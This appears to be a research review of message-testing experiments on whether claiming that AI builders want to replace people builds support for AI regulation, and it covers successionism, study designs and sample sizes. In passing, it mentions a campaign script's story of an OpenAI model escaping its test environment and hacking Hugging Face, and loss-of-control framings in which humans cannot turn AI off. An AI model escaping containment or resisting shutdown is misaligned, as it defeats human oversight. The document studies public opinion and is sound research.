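# Does the message "they want to replace you" build support for AI regulation? The evidence from message tests

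## What the message claims and how its effect can be tested

Campaigners who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) give the public many reasons. Some warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, or that people could lose control of it. Others talk about lost jobs, harm to children, or companies that grow rich at everyone else's expense. A replacement message makes a claim about motive: those who build AI intend it to take people's place in work, in relationships, in making decisions, or as a species. Experiments can test whether this message builds support for regulation, but testing it is difficult because it combines several claims.

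The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that opposes the development of superhuman AI, has used a clear version of this message. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, quoted the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that the technology Silicon Valley corporations are creating is "designed not to help us, but to replace us." As examples, Aguirre said that AI is erasing jobs, creeping into "our most intimate spaces", and influencing young minds. He then called for safety standards like those for other powerful technologies, and never mentioned human extinction in the statement.

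*Protect what's human*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, says in a heading that the big technology companies are "explicitly building AI to replace humankind". The argument under the heading is narrower and concerns only employees. It says that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook have all announced that they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do more or less every task a human can, and that the real customer for such a system is the reader's employer. It then adds, "They want to replace you." The advertisement that Hardin quotes is gentler. It praises the hands that built America and says a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work, without accusing anyone.

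### Successionism proper

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) is a first-hand account of people who hold this view. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, ran an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to replace them. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it, and asked why anyone should stand in AI's way if it could carry the flame much further. The audience applauded. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it was fine if humans did not survive, since AI had learned from human writing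 and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

A successionist message quotes people like these, or attributes such views to technologists. The accusation is stranger than Aguirre's and alleges a different motive. A company that sells software to do an accountant's work wants the money now spent on the accountant's salary, and that motive doesn't depend on its managers' views about cosmic evolution. Successionists, as Vox describes them, also think it wrong to align AI with human values, which is what most AI companies aim to do. Some people inside the companies hold the successionist belief, but it contradicts the companies' declared purpose. The symposium cannot support a campaigner's claim to voters that "the AI companies want AI to succeed us."

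It is also unclear exactly what counts as successionism. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a range of positions. Some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, but even they leave room for digital species to take humanity's place. The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the word itself in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), arguing that many technologists who reject AI successionism still want "posthumans" to supplant the biological species. These posthumans would be transformed people who had merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Vox met a biologist who was keen on merging with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. The distinction matters when designing a test because "They want AI to replace us" and "they want to turn us into something else" could easily get different reactions.

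### Four parts

The replacement message has an accused party, an intention, something that AI would take over, and people who would lose as a result.

A voter who hears "they want to replace you" can't tell whether "they" are the managers of Google or a couple of dozen people. Aguirre accuses Silicon Valley corporations, but a successionist message has to accuse individuals, and the most quotable ones don't necessarily run anything. Richard Sutton, who in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* sees nothing "sacred about human DNA", is an eminent computer scientist at the University of Alberta. It is also unclear how many such people there are. The technologist Jaron Lanier, in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, says the believers are few but "in stations of great influence". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate that 30–40%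 of the AI safety community supports handing control of humanity's future to AI.

The message is distinctive because it alleges intent, which is also the easiest part to deny. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a larger one). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) recounts that many people took this to mean that AI should replace the species, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". They may be right, but they are interpreting his post. In late November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejected the idea that he or his company supports a handover to AI. Williams thinks it reasonable to infer that they do, given Amodei's writing and more explicit statements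 by other Anthropic leaders. Even about jobs, where executives used to be frank, such quotations are becoming rarer. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* reports that executives who once spoke of helping people "destroy jobs" now say they are glad to have been mistaken. Unlike experimenters, campaigners can't present the accusation without a reply.

What AI would take over could be a job, a relationship, humanity's decisions or the species itself. Handover, in Williams's sense, concerns decisions, so people might go on living comfortably while an AI sets the direction. One of Aguirre's examples, influence over young minds, is not obviously replacement unless the machine stands in for a parent or a teacher. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide, describes it that way in the same press release.

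Depending on the version of the message, the people who lose are "us", "you", workers, children, or everyone. In the species-level version, where AI replaces humanity, the accused lose their place along with everybody else, so the familiar story of somebody getting rich at the public's expense doesn't quite fit. This may make the accusation more chilling or harder to believe.

An extinction message warns of a threat to everyone, but it lacks the accused party and the intention. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused as a survey question: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Loss-of-control messages also lack both elements. One item in the survey study *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public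 Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asks whether people agree that once AI systems are advanced enough, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". A job-loss message can also lack an accused party. A corporate-power message, which blames AI companies or the wealthy for using AI to gain money or power, has both the accused party and the intention but may not involve replacement.

| Message | Accused party | Alleged intention | What AI takes over | Who loses |
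|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's statement | Silicon Valley corporations | To replace people, not help them | Jobs, intimate life, influence over the young | "Us" |
| Successionist message | Technologists, by name or as a group | To let AI succeed humanity | Humanity's place as leading intelligence | Everyone |
| Extinction message | Nobody | None | Nothing; people die | Everyone |
| Loss-of-control message | Nobody | None | Decisions, the off switch | Everyone |
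| Job-loss message | Nobody, or employers | None needed | Work | Workers |
| Corporate-power message | AI companies, the wealthy | To gain money or power | Often nothing | Everyone else |

Most of the available evidence concerns the lower rows. An experiment on job loss bears on what AI would take over, and an experiment on corporate greed bears on the accusation. Neither shows the effect of a campaign message that combines them and adds that replacement was the goal from the start.

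### What would count as working

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to three groups. The control group reads nothing about AI. The warning group reads a general statement of AI's risks. The replacement group reads the same statement plus the claim that AI's builders want it to replace people. Everyone then answers the same question about whether they support a policy, such as mandatory safety standards.

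If the replacement claim builds support for regulation, the replacement group should show more support than the warning group. Showing more support than the control group is not enough, since the general warning alone could account for that difference. If the claim causes a backlash, the replacement group would show less support than the control group, perhaps because people found the accusation paranoid or took it for party politics. If the replacement group's support is below the warning group's but above the control group's, the accusation has weakened a good warning without causing a backlash, and a campaigner should still drop it.

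The remaining possibility is that the claim adds nothing, and the warning and replacement groups give about the same answers. This is the hardest result to establish. A measured difference of one point, with a margin of error of six points either way, could reflect either a useful gain or a harmful loss. A researcher can conclude that the claim adds nothing only if the margin is narrow enough to rule out any difference that would matter.

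If a claim raised support among half the public and lowered it equally among the other half, the average effect would be zero. Such a split is plausible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that cited the heads of AI companies, including Musk and Amodei, as witnesses to catastrophic risk. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not. A successionist message also relies on technologists' words, although it uses them as evidence against the speakers.

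Besides policy support, a message might change an issue's salience, the importance people give it compared with other issues. Somebody who already favours safety standards may come to think them more urgent, and a question about support alone would miss that change.

### The tests on offer

The three-group design above is a randomized experiment. Because people are assigned to messages at random, the groups are alike on average beforehand, and any later difference beyond chance comes from the message. Weaker designs produce more striking results that are harder to interpret. Noah Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, had people spend an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% reported more concern and 80% reported more support for federal regulation. But these participants were judging their own change of mind moments after reading a warning,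 and they could probably guess what the researcher hoped to hear. The Harvard survey on existential risk asked its questions before and after a 13-minute talk and a 35-minute conversation, so participants didn't have to estimate how much their views had changed. Even so, people who attend an event on extinction are unlikely to be representative of the public, and the setting may have affected their answers as well as the argument.

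Campaigns often use cheaper methods, such as MaxDiff surveys, in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst item from small sets and the analyst turns their picks into a ranking. The ranking doesn't show whether any of the items persuades people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 respondents, put jobs and children at the top and existential risk at the bottom, but that order could hold whether every message raised support for regulation or none did.

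A dial test records people's reactions moment by moment as they hear a script. In *UK Compass*, a British study of attitudes to AI, respondents continuously rated the persuasiveness of five policy messages on a scale from 0 to 100. The method is good at finding the sentence where an audience loses interest, but less good at predicting what people will think the next day. In *UK Compass*, messages that offered a hopeful vision with no responsible actor and no concrete plan scored well in the moment, then "collapsed on reflection". An accusation might put people off at first but stay with them later, or it might only put them off.

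Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), a polling firm's slide deck, comes from a project that used a forced-choice poll, in which people must pick one of two or more statements. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, people chose between government help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for American technology companies to out-compete the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60% chose help for workers. It is difficult to know what they were rejecting, because the other option combined incentives, international rivalry, corporate profit and job losses, and disliking any one of these would have been reason enough to reject it.

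That is bundling, or putting several claims into one message or question so that nobody can tell their effects apart. Test scripts can have the same problem. Blue Rose also measured how far a political advertisement moved voters toward Democratic candidates, and the script included a projection that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a technology-policy think tank, objects that mainstream economic research does not support a figure anywhere near that high. The objection also matters for campaigners, because even if the advertisement works, they can't tell how much of its effect would remain with an honest number.

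Bundling can also occur between two versions of a script. After its first round of sessions, Engagious replaced the references to Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The audience then found catastrophic risk much more plausible. Engagious credits the story, and may well be right. But the new script also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the risks sound like Hollywood. The sessions also took place weeks apart.

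A test can also run into a ceiling effect, where support is so high before the message that it has little room to rise. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and *UK Compass* found that 85% of British adults wanted stronger laws. Support for more specific or more drastic measures has more room to grow. A Harris survey in MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, while the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reported 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development and 64% for an immediate pause. A message tested only on whether there should be safety standards could appear ineffective because support was already so high.

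### The comparison that would isolate the claim

The main comparison is between the warning group and the replacement group. The control group shows whether the warning has any effect and whether the accusation backfires. The two messages must be identical except for the added claim. If the warning is "AI may soon be too powerful for people to control", the replacement group might read the same sentence followed by "and some of the people building it want it to take our place".

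This comparison still has a problem, because the replacement group reads more text and one more alarming claim than the warning group. Researchers can address this by giving the warning group an extra sentence of the same length about the risk itself. If the replacement group still supports regulation more, the cause could be who is accused, what they are said to intend, or the prospect of humanity losing its place. Separating these explanations requires more groups, such as one that reads about companies that want to automate jobs and another that reads a real quotation from a successionist.

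All this requires a lot of people. For a yes-or-no question, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is support in one group and p₂ is support in the other. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that if the claim truly had no effect the researcher would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

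If support starts at 70% and the replacement claim raises it to 75%, the term in square brackets is 0.21 + 0.1875 = 0.3975. Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives 159, and multiplying by 2.8², or 7.84, gives about 1,250 people per group. For a gain of 3 points, the term in brackets hardly changes, but the divisor falls to 0.0009 and the result rises to about 3,550 per group. With three groups, the totals are roughly 3,750 and 10,650. A poll of 2,000 people, split three ways, could reliably detect only a gain of about seven points or more, which would be a large effect for one added sentence.

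High existing support makes a message's effect harder to detect because fewer people are left to persuade. If a message converts a sixth of the people who don't already support a policy, support rises by five points from 70% but by only 2.3 points from 86%. Detecting that smaller gain takes about 3,200 people per group. A five-point gain from 86% would take only about 635 people per group to detect, but the message would have to convert more than a third of the holdouts. A researcher is better off asking about something contested, such as a pause.

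To detect a five-point difference in how two halves of the public respond to the message, the study needs about four times as many people, or 5,000 per group. If support rises five points in one half and falls five points in the other, the effects cancel out overall, but they differ by ten points, which a study with 1,250 people per group could detect. A well-funded study could therefore detect large, opposite reactions, but probably not a claim that works only slightly better on one party's voters.

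Researchers need about half as many respondents if they ask the policy question both before and after the message and people's two answers correlate at 0.7. But some people will repeat their first answer to be consistent. Studies need more respondents if the sample is weighted to match the population, which reduces its effective size, or if some people skim the message, which dilutes its effect.

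### No direct test of successionist quotations

Searches of academic preprints, news coverage and the wider web found no experiment that measured the effect of reading successionist quotations. They included searches for work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, and by Humans First, a campaign group. Campaigns often don't publish their message tests, so private ones may exist. A comment on *The memetics of AI successionism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists draft slogans that could be tested, including "Humans really do matter" and "Love your neighbor, not computers".

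The nearest published evidence is a Blue Rose survey of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, presented in *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026). It asked about the futures that AI companies regard as success, and 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI, for example. Teslo argues that people reject the outcomes AI companies want as well as the failures, and the poll suggests that what successionists hope for would repel most of the public. As Teslo describes it, though, Blue Rose asked for opinions without showing anyone a message, so there is no control group. People can detest the idea of an AI-run world and still be unmoved by hearing that someone wants one, because they don't believe it, doubt that person will succeed, or already wanted strict rules for other reasons.

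## Experiments on extinction warnings and present-day harms

In several experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to read warnings about AI. None was designed to test the claim that AI's makers want to replace people, so the results only show how people respond to warnings without that accusation. They also show that people can become more worried about AI without becoming much more supportive of regulating it.

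### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

People worry most about nearer harms from AI, such as lost jobs and misinformation, and a message about humanity losing its place might make those seem petty. Critics have long made this complaint about extinction warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

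Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024, recruiting participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's immediate harms to society, a third read about its benefits, and the control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

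The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses. They tested 69 across the three experiments, and testing that many at the 5% level should produce three or four significant results by chance.

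Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the only result that might worry a campaigner, and it just missed significance after the adjustment. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

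This is good evidence that extinction warnings don't make individual readers worry less about present-day harms, but it doesn't show how institutions respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as humanlike, points out that extinction talk could still affect funding or regulators' agendas. Even so, a campaigner who adds a warning about AI replacing the human species to a message about jobs probably won't make the audience less concerned about jobs.

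It is harder to say whether the campaigner would gain anything, because the published results cover beliefs about AI, not policy. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition on responsible AI development and whether people signed it, and in the second experiment they asked about AI governance and policies. Their article gives no results for these questions, but their data are public, so others could analyse the answers.

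### Arguments that lower people's estimates

A full argument might persuade people more than a headline does. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports on four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Respondents estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave their estimate again. AI Impacts calls this a casual and "scrappy" poll, but the results are instructive, partly because they are so messy.

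When the arguments came with counterarguments listed underneath, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Many of those who lowered their estimate said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts attributes the drop to the counterarguments, because estimates rose overall in the polls without them. In the main poll of 500 people, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate started at 24% and rose by about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points. The evidence for even this rise is weak, because chance alone would produce a split of roughly 100 people to 75 about 6% of the time.

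One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but they rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated a genuine argument four out of five for compellingness but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. A message that test audiences call convincing may therefore not raise their estimates of the risk, which is a problem for campaigners who choose messages on that basis.

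Only about 45 people read each argument, which is far too few to rank them. In this sample, arguments about normal human processes getting out of hand raised estimates most, ahead of arguments about dangerous new agents, including one about AI as a "second species". That order would be encouraging for a message that blames people if it held in a larger sample.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. It told people that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on human extinction. A commenter on the report suggested that people who had started with a higher estimate lowered it toward 5%, which seems plausible because the average starting estimate was 24%. Campaigners who quote technologists may therefore reassure an audience with a detail they meant to be alarming.

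By contrast, attendees' estimates rose at the Harvard event on extinction risk described earlier, even though the facilitator raised counterarguments, for example that models trained on human writing might be better at interpreting human values. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean estimate among the 89 people who completed both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs.

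The difference may be because the speaker, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was there to answer the objections, whereas AI Impacts' readers saw objections with no reply. The Harvard audience may also have been easier to persuade, but nobody can tell without a control group. The people accused in a replacement message will deny it, so a test of the message should include their denial.

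### Fear, hope and what people want done

The best evidence on the tone of an extinction message comes from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Johanna, who summarized the work on the Effective Altruism Forum, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors used them or if they got out of control. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

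The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of the fear article's readers rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third as large among those readers as in the control group.

Johanna then asked about two policies. The first was a six-month pause on certain AI development, where the fear article again had the strongest effect. The second was a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. All three articles raised support for the agency above the control group's level, and average support was highest among those who read the hope article.

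The differences among the three articles were not statistically significant, so they don't show that a hopeful tone builds more support for regulation. If the four groups were of equal size, each had about 300 people. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). The experiment could easily have missed a smaller advantage for either tone.

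According to Johanna's explanation for the pattern, people who felt more afraid did support the agency more, but part of the hope article's effect seemed to come from readers believing that regulation would work and finding the article credible. The fear article lost some of its effect on perceived risk because people found it less credible.

This evidence is only suggestive. Johanna randomized the articles but not the beliefs readers held afterward, and someone who already liked the idea of an AI agency would probably also expect it to work. The study also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone might have made the difference, as a commenter on the post pointed out. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without robust hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with some caution.

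A replacement message is probably closer to the fear article, with an added accusation. If the Oxford results hold up, it would suit a campaign for a pause better than one for a new agency. It would also be less persuasive if the accusation made the rest of the message harder to believe. Adding a sentence on how the proposed policy would stop the people accused might increase support for an agency, and it would be cheap to test.

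### Why worry and policy support come apart

Somebody can think AI is dangerous and still shrug at a proposal to regulate it. A rough way to see why is to write down what a policy is worth to that person:

value of the policy = p × H × r − C

Here p is the probability they give to a catastrophe, H is how bad they think it would be, r is the share of the risk they expect the policy to remove, and C is what they expect the policy to cost. Hardly anyone does this calculation, but the formula separates factors that a message can change independently.

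Warnings mostly affect p. Suppose a frightening article raises p from 10% to 20% but leaves the reader thinking that AI is unstoppable, so that r falls from 50% to 25%. Then p × r stays at 5%, and the reader is no more interested in the policy despite being twice as worried.

Trust also affects r. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examines Americans' trust in government, companies and AI systems alongside the risks they perceive. People who distrust AI companies have a reason to want rules for them, but those who distrust the government have a reason to doubt that the rules would work, and many people distrust both. An accusation against technologists could raise support for regulation by convincing people that the companies can't be left to regulate themselves, or lower it by convincing them that the companies are too powerful for any regulator.

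This may be why fear seemed to work better as an argument for a pause than for an agency. Stopping is easier to picture than supervising, so a pause may require less trust in officials' competence. The Oxford data are not enough to confirm or rule out this explanation.

Two larger experiments indicate the size of the gap. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans on a panel that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education. Others read an article on the risks in the same areas, and the control group saw only a short definition of AI. The article on risks made people's expectations about AI's effects more negative by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale (13% of the full scale) and raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points (3.5%).

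The article on benefits made people more optimistic, by 0.40 points, but they still wanted the government to oversee AI and rated regulation as no less important. So the gap appears whether an article raises or lowers optimism.

A flaw in the design could have affected these numbers. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but the control group had no article, so its most impatient members stayed in. Such people may differ from others in their views on AI. The risk group ended up with 877 people and the control group with 1,330.

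Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar gap with a different kind of warning. They assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to read one of two short texts about AI and energy. The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in buildings, and the negative text said that putting AI into every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland. On scales from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 29.4 points (15% of the scale) and raised their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points (3%).

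A ceiling effect explains some of this, but not all. Support for regulation was already 41.7 in the control group, which left 58 points of room above it, and the message raised support by 9% of that room. The control group's rating of AI's environmental effect was 8.5, which left 108 points of room below it, and the message lowered the rating by 27% of that room. The larger figure may also overstate the message's effect, because people who have just read that AI uses a country's worth of electricity know what answer to give when they are next asked whether AI is good for the environment. They have to draw their own conclusion about regulation.

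The effect on regulation is also less certain than the effect on belief. Brodeur and colleagues predicted its direction in advance and used a one-sided test, which gave a 2.7% probability that chance would produce an effect at least that large in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would roughly double that probability, to just above the conventional 5% threshold.

Their positive text had a much bigger effect on policy support, raising support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this was because the text and the subsidy were both about energy efficiency in buildings, whereas the negative text was about AI in general. If so, people's policy views change most when the policy deals with exactly what they have just read about. A message that technologists want to replace humanity might then add little support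 for audits or incident reports, but more for a ban on building systems meant to take over from people.

The length of the message may matter too. An earlier experiment used pictures and a single sentence saying that AI was dangerous and could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who saw this negative message and 58% among people who saw neither a positive nor a negative one. The accusation in a replacement message is often one sentence long, so its effect is probably closer to this than to that of a 400-word article.

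Researchers can also miss a real change if they record only whether people agree. At the Harvard event, 93% of people already agreed beforehand that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, so that share had little room to rise and reached 96%. But the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. The event had no control group, so the size of that rise means little, but it shows why a test of a popular policy should record how strongly people favor it.

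### Messengers, metaphors and motives

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the source. Half of the readers learned that the facts about energy came from a scientific study, and half that they came from a news article. The source made almost no difference, clearly affecting only people's interest in AI-enabled fridges.

That result doesn't carry over to a successionist message. The scientist and the journalist were both passing on information about electricity, and neither was admitting anything about themselves. When a campaigner quotes a technologist who would be content for AI to succeed humanity, the quotation matters mostly because of who said it, and it would presumably be much less persuasive coming from someone unknown. Testing this would require attributing the same words to different speakers, such as the head of an AI company and an obscure researcher.

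The FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that studies how wording affects public understanding, has tested many more ways of assigning responsibility. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, run between July 2022 and March 2023, as well as interviews and focus groups. Most of the messages dealt with bias, for example in policing software that learns from the arrest records of neighborhoods the police have long over-patrolled. Participants read a short message or none, then rated statements about AI and a list of policies.

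FrameWorks Institute came close to testing the effect of adding an accused party to a warning. It compared a message saying that AI echoes society's biases with a version saying that it echoes the interests of people in positions of power. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75% above the control group's after the first version and 6.5% above it after the second, and only the second difference was statistically significant. Blaming the powerful seems to have helped people see the harm. But the message described the harm as unintentional, so unlike a replacement message, it didn't give the culprits a motive.

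FrameWorks asked about support for measures such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI products cause harm and creating a federal commission to regulate AI, but its published graphs show gains in understanding and none in policy support. The graphs also omit two messages that called the system rigged, one blaming the wealthy and powerful in general and the other blaming big corporations. The last of the surveys ended within months of ChatGPT's release, when most people had far less experience of AI than they have now.

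The FrameWorks Institute would probably advise against a replacement message. It found that people tend to see AI and humanity as opponents, which feeds fears of replacement and makes it harder to notice the humans who design and use the technology. It recommends explaining that AI finds patterns in data and isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, people who had thought AI might take over seemed reassured by this explanation and began to talk about AI as something humans could control.

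In the formula, that definition lowers p and raises r. A campaigner who thinks a takeover is a real danger would call the lower p false reassurance. Raising r is worthwhile, but a replacement message might do it in another way. It tells people that somebody is choosing to build this technology, which a law can forbid.

According to the FrameWorks Institute, people are quick to blame individual "bad actors" and therefore underestimate the need to regulate an industry. Its toolkit for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises against "overemphasizing individual intent" when explaining bias. That advice concerns prejudiced programmers, so it may not apply to messages about people who look forward to humanity's successors. Still, quoting a few eccentric technologists could lead people to want those individuals removed rather than the industry regulated.

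### Willingness to act

Some experiments also asked people what they themselves intended to do. In the Oxford study, people who read either the fear article or the hope article were more inclined than the control group to look for information about AI risk and to start a conversation about it in the next six months. The effects were small, and Johanna found that stronger emotions of either kind went with stronger intentions. The negative text about energy lowered people's expected use of chatbots by 9.3 points on the 200-point scale, a larger shift than it produced in support for regulation. So a warning can lead people to avoid AI without making them much more interested in politics.

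*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the most relevant trial, by the British research organization Social Change Lab. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

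The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index probably measures each harm relative to the best performer. The extinction message's score of 14 suggests that it moved people less than the other messages did, but not necessarily that it moved almost nobody. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* attributes the weakness of extinction messages partly to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death.

By the end of the trial, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, but the post doesn't break the signatures down by message, so it's unclear which harm persuaded people to sign. The results also may not apply in the United States. Social Change Lab's funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk* planned experiments in both countries, but according to the LessWrong post, there is no representative American study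 of what moves people to act.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. This is perhaps the most encouraging finding in these experiments for a replacement message, because an extinction message can frighten people without giving them anyone in particular to be angry with. But angry people may have been more willing to act before they read anything. A test of the replacement message should therefore record anger and signatures as well as policy support.

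An identifiable victim may strengthen a message in some of the same ways as a villain. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a comparison of stories about AI risk. The most compelling story had an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, although it was hypothetical and the others came from real news reports. The replacement of the human species has no such victim yet. Someone who has lost a job to AI could fill the role, but UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that telling people job-threatening AI was imminent did not significantly raise their alarm.

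### How long the effects last

None of the recent experiments reports a follow-up weeks later, and Brodeur and colleagues explicitly leave to future research how long their effects last. Campaigners need to know this duration because people vote and write to their representatives long after seeing an advertisement.

In an older experiment, reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander used the last digit of readers' birth dates to assign them one of four essays on AI risk or an unrelated essay about whether the world is a simulation. Concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and the differences among the four essays immediately after reading were not statistically significant. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained, and all four AI risk groups were still more concerned than the control group.

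The participants were readers of a blog that often discussed the subject, and 60% of them already had at least a pretty good familiarity with the debate. A commenter counted 3,627 people in the first survey and 2,347 in the second, a drop of 35%, and those who came back may have been the ones who cared most. Slate Star Codex reports questions about concern and about the likelihood of developments such as an AI turning hostile, but none about policy, so even this experiment can't show whether a change in policy support would last a month.

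## Experiments on job loss and replacement by machines

Job loss ranks at or near the top of people's worries about AI in polls, so campaigners often treat it as their safest subject. Political scientists have been testing for years whether warnings about jobs change what people want from the government. Job loss is the most ordinary form of the replacement message, so these experiments show roughly what "machines will take your place" achieves without an added accusation. Psychologists have separately asked whether people mind losing their place to a machine for reasons other than money. How well a warning that machines will replace the human species works depends on the answer.

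### A politician's warning about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. It randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three statements by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised policies to promote the technology. The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

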